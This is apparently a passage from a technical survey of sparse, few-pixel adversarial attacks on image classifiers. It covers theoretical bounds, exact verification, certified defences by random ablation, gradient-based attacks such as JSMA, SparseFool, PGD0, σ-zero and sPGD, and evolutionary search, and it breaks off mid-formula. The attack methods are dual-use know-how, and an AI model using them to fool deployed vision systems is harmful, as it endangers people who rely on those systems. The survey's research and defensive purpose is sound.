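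They tested the method on MNIST, using a network with one hidden layer of 256 neurons and 95.72% accuracy. For ten classes, the predicted number of pixel changes is 11. They chose the 11 pixels that varied most across the training images and ran the randomised search 1,000 times. Many runs failed, but the successful ones turned a 7 into each of the other nine digits, always by changing the same 11 pixels. With only 10 pixels, the search found no successful changes.

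The argument does not depend on which pixels are chosen. If it held without restriction, nearly any of the roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ sets of 11 MNIST pixels would work, so it would not be surprising that attacks find one. The argument would also apply to adversarially trained networks, since adversarial training changes neither the number of classes nor the network's piecewise linear form.

The figure m + 1 is less useful for predicting how many pixels an attack needs. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it gives 1,001 channel values, or at least 334 pixels, far more than the 78 in the traffic-light example. The method reproduces every score of the target image, whereas an ordinary attack only has to bring one margin below zero.

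### When pixel values have limits

The more serious difficulty is that real pixels cannot rise by 40, so Shamir and colleagues' analysis does not apply directly to images, as they acknowledge. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) shows how much this limit can matter, even for a linear classifier.

In their example, the d inputs lie between −1 and 1, no weight is larger than 1/√d in size, and the image's weighted sum is at least 1. If the label changes when the sum reaches 0, an attacker who changes only one input must move it by at least √d. For an MNIST-sized image, that is 28, or 14 times the width of the valid range.

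Within the valid range, changing one input lowers the sum by at most 2/√d, so the attacker has to change at least √d/2 inputs. This is 14 pixels for MNIST. For a colour image of ImageNet size, it is 194 channel values, which takes at least 65 pixels. An attack on a classifier with a few large weights could need far fewer changes. This example has only two classes, yet the required number of pixels grows with the size of the image, so the number of classes alone does not determine how many pixels an attack needs.

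Shamir and colleagues suggest changing more inputs by smaller amounts, but leave the trade-off as an open problem. They also describe a result by Shafahi and colleagues (2018) that does keep pixels within range. It guarantees that changing a number of pixels proportional to √n is enough to produce an untargeted adversarial example. That number grows more slowly than the image, but the guarantee is weaker than one that depends only on the number of classes.

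Daniely and Schacham measure perturbations in the ℓ2 norm and study ReLU networks with random weights, in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that, for any non-zero input x, following the gradient for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. So a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy for most networks of a given kind.

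They also trained networks of two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits, with every image scaled to a length of 28. For most of the 1,000 images tested, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. The theorem assumes random weights and layers that are each narrower than the last, whereas these networks had trained weights and 100 neurons in every hidden layer. The experiment therefore suggests that the theorem's conclusion extends beyond its assumptions. But the perturbations are small in ℓ2 and may change every pixel, so the experiment does not show how hard the ℓ0 problem typically is.

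### How close do attacks come to the minimum?

For small networks and a few pixels, exact verifiers can either prove that no change to k pixels alters the label or find one that does. An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one.

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, checks many sets of pixels at once with a covering design. This is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block. For example, the blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. If the verifier proves that no change to a block's pixels, even all of them at once, alters the label, it has proved the same for every k-pixel set inside that block. One such proof for a block of 50 pixels covers about 2.1 million sets of five.

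If the proof for a block fails, Calzone covers that block with smaller ones and tries again. It sends blocks of only k pixels to an exact but slow solver. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces Calzone's successor, CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes and estimates in advance which covering will take the least time.

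The proof for each block relies on a lower bound for the margin. The verifier encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. If the minimum of this function over all permitted changes is positive, the label cannot change. Calzone and the original CoVerD let every pixel in the block vary, although the attacker can change at most k. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) accounts for this limit by computing how much each pixel can lower the linear function and subtracting only the k largest amounts, much like the sorting method that solves the attack on a linear classifier.

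In one worked example, a neuron has a value of 3.95, and its three inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three may change, the lower bound is −12. If only two may change, it is −10.6. A stretched version of the ℓ1 ball is easier to describe and has nearly the same volume as the smallest convex region around all the permitted changes, but it gives a looser bound of −19.15 because it allows one input to move by twice its valid range. The tighter bounding method made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

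Without the division into blocks, the bound could not prove any image safe against one-pixel changes on the largest MNIST network tested, although exact verification had shown that 94 of the 97 correctly classified images were safe. On a small CIFAR-10 network, exact verification showed that 61 of 70 images were safe. The other nine have a true minimum of one pixel.

The branch-and-bound verifier in *FocusBranch* can also specify a few of the changed pixels and leave the rest of the budget free. For example, if it proves that no attack within the budget can include pixel 12, it can discard every set containing that pixel. It first samples some cases to estimate whether this or a covering design will be faster. At five pixels, it completed 641 of 740 proofs within half an hour each, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the improved bound and 100 for the original CoVerD.

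The tests covered 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 neurons, though tests on the largest network and the only CIFAR-10 network went no further than three pixels. The researchers first removed every image for which they already knew an attack within the budget, mostly from running σ-zero. This table totals the results, counting each image-network pair as one case.

| Pixels allowed | Cases with no known attack | Proved safe | Share |
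|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

These numbers also show how good the attacks were. On the 11 networks tested at every budget, 940 cases had no known attack at three pixels and 849 had none at four, so the smallest known attack in the other 91 cases used exactly four pixels. The verifier proved all 940 cases safe at three pixels, so those 91 attacks were as small as possible.

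By the same calculation, the best known attack used five pixels in 109 cases. At least 99 of those attacks were minimal, because the verifier left only ten cases undecided at four pixels. A network-by-network count shows that at least 33 of the 94 six-pixel attacks were minimal. This proportion is lower because more proofs run out of time, and the attacks may be no worse.

On small networks trained to recognise digits and clothing, a gradient-based attack usually finds the exact minimum when that minimum is four or five pixels. This is good evidence that these networks are far from the worst case. The result may not carry over to a network the size of ResNet-50 or to perturbations of dozens of pixels, where these verifiers cannot check the answer.

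### Certificates from random ablation

For larger networks, *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) changes the classifier to make it easier to certify. The method keeps r randomly chosen pixels and replaces the rest with a symbol for "no information". A base network trained on such images then classifies the result. The method repeats this for thousands of random choices and returns the class with the most votes.

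Suppose an attacker changes k of the image's n pixels. Whenever the retained pixels include none of the changed ones, the base network receives exactly the same input as before and casts the same vote. The chance of this is

C(n − k, r) / C(n, r),

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r pixels from n. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, of which the method keeps 45, and an attacker who changes eight, the formula becomes

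739/784 × 738/783 × … × 732/777 ≈ 0.62.

The attack can therefore affect at most 38% of the votes. If the true class started with more than 88%, it still has more than half after the attack, whichever eight pixels the attacker changed and whatever their new colours. Here is the same calculation for other values of k:

| Changed pixels | Chance that the retained pixels miss them all | Vote share needed |
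|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.79 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.62 | 88% |
| 11 | 0.52 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.49 | impossible |

With 45 retained pixels, even a unanimous vote cannot certify an image against 12 changes. Keeping fewer pixels allows certification against more changes but gives the base network less information. With five pixels, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered digits was 32%, compared with 96.7% for 45.

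There are too many possible choices to run them all, so Levine and Feizi estimate the vote shares from 10,000 random ones, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. Counting misclassified images as failures, the median certificate was eight pixels on MNIST, seven on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 61% on ImageNet. Each prediction also takes thousands of runs of the base network.

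The Pointwise attack needed a median of 31 pixels to fool the same MNIST classifier, against a certified median of eight. The median true minimum therefore lies somewhere from nine to 31 pixels. Pointwise needed only nine pixels for an ordinary convolutional network, so the voting seems to make the classifier more robust, and the certificate does not carry over to a network that classifies the whole image at once. Neither ablation nor the exact verifiers can show how far the 78-pixel attack on the traffic light is from the minimum.

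The gap between eight and 31 may come partly from the attack, since a better one might need fewer pixels, and partly from the certificate, which uses only the vote shares. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives a slightly sharper condition and proves that nobody can improve on it for the top label without knowing more about the base network. For any perturbation larger than the condition allows, some base network with the same vote shares would produce a tie or a different label.

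Together with better estimates of the vote shares, this certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 test images and 60.8% of ImageNet test images against any five-pixel change, up from 61.0% and 58.6% with Levine and Feizi's original estimates. Jia and colleagues propose using information about the actual base network to certify more pixels.

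## Why do gradients fail here, and how do gradient-based attacks work around it?

A gradient describes how a smooth quantity responds to a small change. In a sparse attack, the pixel count and the predicted label are not smooth, and the changes to the pixels are not small. White-box attacks, which have full access to the network, can work around the lack of smoothness, but the size of the pixel changes still limits how reliable the gradient is.

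### Three obstacles

The number of changed pixels rises or falls in whole steps. Take the greyscale image from earlier, with values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and suppose an attacker has lowered the last pixel to 0.1. The count is 1. It stays at 1 if the pixel rises to 0.5 or even 0.899, and falls to 0 only at exactly 0.9. The slope of the count is therefore zero at every value except 0.9, where the count jumps and has no slope. Gradient descent adjusts each value according to the slope, so the count can't guide it to restore a changed pixel or to pick which untouched pixel to change next.

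The predicted label behaves much the same way. As in the traffic-light example, it can stay the same while the scores change, so its slope is zero everywhere except on the decision boundary, where the label switches and the slope is undefined.

A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the margin instead. The loss function in *σ-zero* is the margin, cut off at zero, plus 1 if the label is still correct. The attack sets the gradient of the second term to zero everywhere, and the paper reports that this makes no difference to the results. An attacker who sees only labels can't compute the margin and needs a different kind of search.

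The third obstacle is the size of the change. The gradient of the margin is exact only for infinitely small changes, but a sparse attack may turn a black pixel white in one move, so the gradient at black may poorly predict the margin at white.

### How wrong a prediction from the gradient can be

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* derives a limit on this error for a single pixel. Let m be the margin and x′ the current image. The attacker changes one more pixel, i, by v, a list of C numbers, one per channel (C is 1 for a greyscale image and 3 for a colour image). Let gᵢ be the list of the gradient's slopes for that pixel, also one per channel. The predicted change in the margin is ⟨gᵢ, v⟩, the sum of each slope times the change in its channel.

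The true change, Δm, can differ from the prediction because the slopes themselves change along the way. The constant λᵢ limits how fast they do so. If the pixel's colour moves by a distance s, the list of slopes moves by at most λᵢs. The derivation then runs as follows:

1. Make the change gradually, and let t be the fraction completed, from 0 to 1. At t = 0, the margin changes at exactly the predicted rate, ⟨gᵢ, v⟩.
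2. At fraction t, the colour has moved by t‖v‖₂, so the slopes differ from gᵢ by at most λᵢt‖v‖₂.
3. The margin's rate of change is the slopes multiplied by v. It therefore differs from the predicted rate by at most λᵢt‖v‖₂².
4. Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most λᵢ‖v‖₂²/2, because t averages ½ along the way.
5. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖₂² is at most C.

The result is

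|Δm − ⟨gᵢ, v⟩| ≤ λᵢC/2.

For example, suppose that raising a black greyscale pixel to brightness t gives a margin of 0.5 − 0.4t + 0.6t². The slope at black is −0.4, so raising the pixel to 0.1 should lower the margin by 0.04, and it lowers it by 0.034. Raising the pixel to 1 should lower the margin by 0.4, but the margin rises by 0.2. Here λ is 1.2 and C is 1, so the bound is 0.6, which equals the error at t = 1.

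Gradients predict the effect of small changes much more reliably. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, each channel can change by only about 0.03. Compared with a full change, the predicted effect of one pixel is about 32 times smaller, but the bound on its error is about 1,000 times smaller because it depends on the square of the change. This is one reason methods that work well for ℓ∞ attacks carry over poorly to sparse ones.

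An attacker who knew λᵢ could use the bound for two tests. Changing a pixel is certain to lower the margin if the predicted drop is larger than λᵢC/2. Changing one pixel is certain to lower it more than changing another if the first pixel's predicted drop is larger by more than the sum of the two error bounds.

Nobody knows λᵢ, and the paper does not estimate it. The derivation also assumes that slopes change gradually. In a ReLU network, they stay constant within each linear piece and jump at its edge, so no finite λᵢ holds across an edge. The prediction is exact until the first ReLU switches, so all of the error comes from these switches. The bound explains why the gradient can mislead, but how often it does has to be measured.

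### Ranking pixels by their slopes

One of the earliest sparse attacks picks pixels directly from the gradient. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced what later papers call the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, or JSMA. It is a targeted attack. Write Fⱼ for the network's output for class j, and t for the target class. The attack computes the slope of every output with respect to every pixel and gives pixel i the saliency

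S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|.

The first factor is how fast brightening the pixel raises the target class's score, and the second is how fast it lowers the combined score of the other classes. If brightening the pixel would lower the target's score or raise the others' combined score, the pixel's saliency is zero. The attack turns the most salient pixels fully white, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the network outputs the target class. A second version of the formula finds pixels to darken.

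Very few single pixels pass both tests, so JSMA searches for pairs. In Papernot and colleagues' example, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and fails because it raises the other classes slightly. Another has slopes of −0.5 and −6, and fails because it lowers the target slightly. Their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, so the pair passes.

On MNIST, the attack made LeNet, an early convolutional network, classify images as the chosen digit in 97.10% of cases. It changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and took less than a second per image.

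JSMA's search over pairs does not scale to large images. An MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, whereas an ImageNet image has 150,528 channel values, which form about 11 billion pairs. *SparseFool* left JSMA out of its ImageNet comparison because the search takes too much computation. JSMA also never reverses a choice. Once a pixel is white, the attack removes it from the search, so the change stays even if later changes make it unnecessary. And JSMA makes each full-sized change based on a slope measured at the starting colour, so it has no protection against the third obstacle.

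### Replacing the count with the ℓ1 norm

SparseFool avoids the step function by minimising the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all changes. Unlike the pixel count, this sum falls steadily as a changed pixel moves back towards its original value. Minimising it also tends to change few pixels when the boundary between two classes is flat. If raising one pixel by 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.5, and raising another by 0.1 lowers it by 0.3, the smallest total change that crosses the boundary alters only the first pixel.

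The boundary of a neural network is not flat, so SparseFool approximates it with a flat one. It first runs DeepFool, an earlier attack that finds a nearby misclassified image in the ℓ2 norm, and takes the result as a point x_B on the boundary. The difference between the gradients of the two classes' scores at x_B gives a weight for each input value, w. The task becomes

minimise ‖r‖₁ subject to w·(x + r − x_B) = 0,

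where r is the perturbation and x + r must stay within the valid range. SparseFool takes the value with the largest weight and changes it as far as needed to reach the flat boundary. If the value hits the end of its range first, the attack leaves it there and continues with the next-largest weight.

An attack must keep pixel values within the valid range. A version of DeepFool adapted to the ℓ1 norm fooled VGG-16, a convolutional network, on almost 100% of ImageNet images by changing 0.037% of the pixels, about 19 per image. But many of the new values were outside the valid range, and clipping them to it reduced the success rate to 13%.

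Even with a flat boundary, the perturbation with the smallest ℓ1 norm does not always change the fewest pixels. Suppose a weighted sum has to rise by 4, and two greyscale pixels can help. The first has a weight of 5 but can rise by only 0.1. The second has a weight of 4 and can rise by 1. SparseFool starts with the larger weight and gains 0.5 from the first pixel, then raises the second by 0.875 to gain the remaining 3.5. This gives the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, 0.975, but changes two pixels. Raising only the second pixel by 1 would have been enough, with an ℓ1 norm of 1. Sorting pixels by the most each can add to the sum, which solves the untargeted attack on a linear classifier, finds this one-pixel answer.

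The more basic limitation is that replacing ℓ0 with ℓ1 doesn't change the constraint that the network must misclassify the image. The ℓ1 norm is convex, which means that the norm of a weighted average of two perturbations is never larger than the same weighted average of their norms. If the constraints are convex too, as they are with a flat decision boundary, any local minimum is also a global one. But the misclassification constraint need not be convex, so this guarantee may not hold.

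The set of misclassified images can be non-convex, so a search can settle in a local minimum whichever norm it minimises. For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input, the original image is (0, 0), and the label changes when either pixel reaches 0.9. The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both misclassified, but (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, is not.

SparseFool's flat approximation of the boundary is accurate only near x_B, and a few large pixel changes can move the image far from that point. The label therefore often stays the same after the first round, so the attack computes a new boundary point and new weights from the current image and repeats the step. It can also aim beyond the estimated boundary. Aiming further makes the attack finish sooner and succeed more often, but changes more pixels.

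### What happens at and near the ℓ1 norm

Other attacks limit the perturbation's ℓ1 norm and raise the network's error as far as they can within that limit. How many pixels they change then depends heavily on the algorithm. *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares ordinary projected gradient descent with the Frank–Wolfe method. Each Frank–Wolfe step uses the gradient to estimate which perturbation within the limit would raise the error most. Under an ℓ1 limit, that perturbation always changes only the value with the steepest slope, by the full amount allowed. The method then moves part of the way towards that perturbation, so ten steps can change at most ten values.

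On CIFAR-10 images and the convolutional network ResNet-56, ten Frank–Wolfe steps changed an average of 2.78 of the 3,072 channel values, while projected gradient descent changed about 2,957 under the same limit. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 94.37% to 92.08% with Frank–Wolfe and to 94.19% with projected gradient descent.

The results were weak largely because the sizes of all the changes could add up to at most 64/255, or about 0.25. Even an attack that changed only one channel of one pixel could move that value through only about a quarter of its range. Changing a pixel from black to white requires an ℓ1 norm of 3. An ℓ1 limit restricts the large changes that a pixel budget allows, so results under one are weak evidence about the other.

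In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) varied the norm, attacking nine networks on four datasets under ℓp limits with p between 1 and 2. They tuned each limit so that accuracy fell to a third of its original value. On average, sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 rather than at p = 1. They measured sparsity mainly by how unevenly the change was spread over the image, as economists measure income inequality. By that measure, a perturbation with a few large changes and thousands of tiny ones counts as sparse, even though it changes thousands of pixels.

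When Duhme and colleagues counted changed pixels instead, the choice of algorithm mattered again. For most networks, a projection method at p = 1 changed more pixels than a Frank–Wolfe method at p = 1.01, although the two limits are nearly the same. An ℓ1 limit therefore doesn't guarantee that an attack stays within k pixels.

### Keeping only the largest changes

PGD₀, the white-box attack by Croce and Hein, enforces the pixel budget directly. It takes a gradient step that may alter every pixel, then projects the result onto the ℓ0 ball by moving to the closest image that has valid colours and differs from the original in at most k pixels.

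Finding the closest such image sounds like a search over all sets of k pixels, but sorting is enough. Let x be the original image and u the image after the gradient step. The attack first clips every value in u to between 0 and 1, which gives z. It then computes a gain for each pixel i, adding over the colour channels j:

φᵢ = Σⱼ(uᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ)² − Σⱼ(uᵢⱼ − zᵢⱼ)².

This gain is how much closer to u the result will be if pixel i takes its clipped value instead of its original one. Each pixel's gain is independent of the other pixels, so the attack keeps the changes to the k pixels with the largest gains and restores the rest.

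Here is the calculation for five greyscale pixels and a budget of two:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, x | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| After the gradient step, u | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Clipped, z | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (u − x)² | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| (u − z)² | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gain, φ | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.77 |
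| Result | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |

The attack keeps pixels 5 and 1. The gradient step moved pixel 3 by 0.7 and pixel 1 by 0.4, but pixel 3 was already nearly white and could rise by only 0.1. Without the second term in the gain, the attack would have chosen pixel 3 over pixel 1.

The projection is exact, but the image closest to u is not necessarily the one most likely to fool the network. The gradient step was calculated for changing all five pixels together, and the projection then cancelled three of the changes. A pixel that changed a lot may also affect the margin less than one that changed only a little.

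The set of changed pixels also tends to get stuck. The projection resets pixel 2 to 0.5, while pixel 1 keeps its change of 0.4. If pixel 1's value stays the same, pixel 2 can replace it only by changing by more than 0.4 in a single step. Smaller steps do not add up, because each projection undoes the previous step. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in a local maximum of the loss.

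### Smoothing the count

σ-zero replaces the step function with a smooth curve. If δᵢ is the change to input value i, the attack approximates the ℓ0 norm by

Σᵢ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number, 0.001 by default. Each term is 0 for an unchanged value and close to 1 for a large change. The attack minimises the margin loss plus this sum divided by the number of input values. It counts channel values, not pixels.

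For σ = 0.001, the terms and their slopes are:

| Change to one value | True count | Smooth count | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

The smooth count has a useful slope only for small changes. At a change of 0.5, its curve is almost as flat as the step function it replaces. A larger σ would give large changes more slope but make the sum a worse estimate of the count. The slope also disappears close to zero, so gradient descent shrinks small changes without ever removing them completely. When the researchers used the smooth count on its own, the attack altered every input value, most of them slightly.

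σ-zero therefore adds a threshold, and after each step it resets every change smaller than the threshold to exactly zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises a little whenever the image is misclassified, to make the perturbation sparser, and falls when it is not. Before each step, the attack also rescales the gradient so that its largest entry is 1. As the first step has size 1, only values whose slopes are at least 30% of the steepest one can survive the threshold.

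The combination works well, but it has a bias towards large changes. Once the image is misclassified, the margin loss is zero and only the smooth count has a gradient. Suppose two changes remain, of 0.4 and 0.9. The smooth count is about 11 times as steep at 0.4 as at 0.9, so after rescaling, the smaller change shrinks by the full step and the larger by only 9% of it. The smaller change soon falls below the threshold, even if the network is far more sensitive to it. If the label then reverts, the margin loss becomes positive again and the attack has to make the network misclassify the image again.

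A smooth count can also treat several values as a unit. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, add one term of the form

1 − exp(−(sum of squared changes in the group)/(2σ²))

for each group of values. If a group consists of the three channels of one pixel, the total approximates the number of changed pixels, so changing a second channel of the same pixel costs almost nothing extra. Groups can also be overlapping blocks of neighbouring pixels, which leads to changes in compact regions.

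This solves the problem of counting channels, but the curve is again flat for large changes. Heshmati and colleagues prove that their method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole objective is zero. The perturbation at that point may not change the fewest pixels, even compared with nearby perturbations.

### Separating positions from colours

Zhong and Liu's attack, sPGD, is the white-box member of sparse-AutoAttack. It splits the perturbation into two parts,

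δ = p × m,

where p holds a proposed colour change for every pixel in the image, and the mask m is 1 for the k pixels in the support and 0 for all others. For p, the only limit is that colours must stay valid. The attack can therefore move each channel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the network's error, as in an ordinary ℓ∞ attack.

The mask is harder to optimise because it contains only zeros and ones. sPGD gives each pixel a continuous priority, m̃ᵢ, and puts the k pixels with the highest priorities in the mask. Each iteration updates the colours, moves the priorities along their gradient and then selects the top k pixels again.

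Selecting the top k brings back the first obstacle. A slight change in a priority usually leaves the selection as it was, so the slope is zero. When computing the gradient, sPGD ignores the selection and pretends that the mask is s(m̃ᵢ), where s is the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The gradient for a pixel's priority is then

(slope of the loss at pixel i) × pᵢ × s′(m̃ᵢ),

with the first product added up over the colour channels.

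This gives a direction for every pixel, including those outside the mask, but it brings back the third obstacle. The slope multiplied by the proposed colour change is the same kind of first-order prediction as ⟨gᵢ, v⟩ above, and the proposed change may span the pixel's whole range. sPGD also continues from each updated image without checking whether it is better than the last, so if the predictions are wrong, the search can move steadily in the wrong direction.

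The mask can get stuck too. With a budget of one pixel and priorities of 2.0 and 1.2, the gap between the two priorities may narrow for several iterations without affecting the image. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the attack has not yet succeeded, sPGD draws new random priorities.

The colours pose a similar difficulty. The proposed colours of pixels outside the mask have no effect on the image, so their true gradient is zero and they never improve. Zhong and Liu's second version of the attack multiplies the gradient by s(m̃) instead of m, which updates the colours of all pixels. The true gradient is better for refining the current support, and the altered one is better for exploring new pixels. Neither is better on every network, and sparse-AutoAttack runs both.

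### How far can an attacker trust the gradient?

All of these attacks use gradients to predict the effect of large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested such predictions on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks. The researchers ran a search on images held out from the final evaluation, stopped it partway, and examined the images on which it had not yet succeeded. For each image, they changed one pixel at a time, adding each pixel outside the support and removing each pixel inside it, and compared the true change in the margin with the prediction.

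In each channel, an added pixel took the maximum value if the margin's slope was negative and the minimum if it was positive. A greyscale pixel with a value of 0.3 and a slope of −2 would turn white, with a predicted drop in the margin of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. For a pixel already changed, the prediction is how much the margin would rise if the pixel went back to its original colour.

The table gives the correlations between the predicted and true effects shortly before step 1,000 of the search. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means higher predictions tend to go with lower true values. The first column of figures compares the sizes of the effects, and the other two compare only how the pixels rank.

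| Networks | Adding: size | Adding: order | Removing: order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard training | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, four trained against ℓ∞ attacks | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, four CNNs trained against ℓ∞ attacks | 0.17 to 0.19 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, four CNNs trained against ℓ2 attacks | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
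| CIFAR-10, two CNNs trained against sPGD | −0.29 and −0.13 | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |

The remaining CIFAR-10 network, a transformer, has figures close to those of the CNNs trained against ℓ2 attacks.

On ImageNet, the gradient is nearly useless for predicting how much a new pixel will help, and the pixels it ranks highest can even harm the attack. On a ResNet-18 trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the gradient predicted that adding one of the top 0.1% of pixels outside the support (about 50 per image) would lower the margin by 0.074 on average, but the margin rose by 0.020. On one of the ResNet-50 networks, the predicted drop was 0.079, but the margin rose by 0.053. The pixels with the steepest slopes are also those where the slope changes fastest, so the error bound is weakest there.

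On the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, the gradient overstates the effect of the top pixels, but an attacker who picked them would still make progress. For one of these networks, the top 0.1% of pixels had a predicted effect of −0.461 and a true effect of −0.072.

On all five ImageNet networks, the gradient's predictions about removing pixels from the perturbation are far more reliable than its predictions about adding them. An attack that has used its whole budget must remove one pixel to add another, so it benefits from the gradient being a good guide to which one to remove. On the four CIFAR-10 CNNs trained against ℓ∞ attacks, however, the gradient ranked additions slightly more reliably than removals. The error bound does not explain the difference between adding and removing, because restoring a pixel can be as large a change as altering it. Part of the reason may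 be that an ImageNet attacker has to rank about 50,000 candidates for addition, most of which hardly affect the margin, but only a few dozen for removal.

The researchers also tested whether the error comes from interactions between pixels. They compared the effect of swapping two pixels with the sum of the separate effects of adding one and removing the other. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on every network. For a single swap, most of the error therefore seems to come from the size of the change at one pixel, and little from interactions between the two, which is consistent with the third obstacle.

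The gradient is somewhat better at choosing a colour than at choosing a position. A colour pixel has eight extreme values, with each channel at its minimum or maximum, so a random guess finds the best one 12.5% of the time. The gradient found it 26–36% of the time on the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, and 15–23% of the time on ImageNet. Picking a colour requires only the signs of three slopes, while picking a position requires comparing the sizes of thousands of predictions, each with its own error.

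These differences help explain which attack works better on which network. Across the 12 CIFAR-10 networks, sPGD did better relative to Sparse-RS, which doesn't use gradients, when the order for removing pixels was more reliable (rank correlation 0.94). sPGD was stronger on all five networks with a reliability of at least 0.36 and weaker on the other seven, where reliability was at most 0.25.

The two networks in the last row of the table are the most extreme case. Zhong and Liu trained them on images altered by 20 iterations of sPGD. On both networks, the pixels that the gradient ranks highest tend to be worse choices than those it ranks lowest, for both adding and removing. One likely reason is that training against sPGD favours any weights that make sPGD fail. Such weights can make the network harder to fool, but they can also make its gradient rank the wrong pixels highest. High robust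 accuracy against sPGD alone therefore cannot show which has happened. Sparse-RS breaks many more images on both networks.

Even there, the gradient may still be useful. On one of the two networks, an attack that uses the gradient to propose pixels, but accepts a change only if the true loss falls, succeeded on more images than Sparse-RS. The measurements of single changes don't explain this result, and the paper lists it as an open question.

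## How does evolutionary search work when the model returns scores?

Evolutionary search submits a batch of altered images to the model, ranks them by the scores it gets back, and builds the next batch from the better ones. Each query measures the effect of a full-sized change, so the search avoids the errors of using a gradient to predict large changes. However, it needs many queries, because each one gives the result for a single candidate, while one gradient gives a slope for every pixel in the image.

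### Population, mutation, recombination and selection

The population is the set of candidates the search holds at one time. In a sparse attack, a candidate can be a list of pixels with their new colours. Its fitness can be the margin of the altered image, in which case lower is better.

The search creates new candidates by recombination, which joins parts of two existing candidates, and mutation, which changes part of one at random. It then queries the model with each new image and selects which candidates stay in the population.

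Suppose the traffic-light photograph has a margin of 0.9 and the attacker may change two pixels. The population consists of A and B, and the search makes one new candidate by each operation:

| Candidate | Changed pixels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 80 | 0.6 |
| B | 31 and 200 | 0.7 |
| Recombination of A and B | 5 and 31 | 0.4 |
| Mutation of A | 5 and 81 | 0.65 |

If selection keeps the best two candidates, A and the recombined candidate survive. Selection discards B, but the recombined candidate still contains B's useful pixel, number 31.

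Selection depends only on which of two margins is lower, so the same candidates would survive if every margin were multiplied by ten or cubed. The search therefore doesn't have to compute a slope, and the fitness function can have jumps and flat stretches. But when all candidates tie, as the one-pixel changes do in the four-vertex network described earlier, the margins give no basis for choosing between them.

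### Differential evolution

The best-known evolutionary sparse attack uses differential evolution, a general method that Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, designed for functions without usable gradients. Each candidate is a list of numbers. To challenge candidate i, the method picks three other candidates at random, r1, r2 and r3, and computes

v = x_r1 + F × (x_r2 − x_r3),

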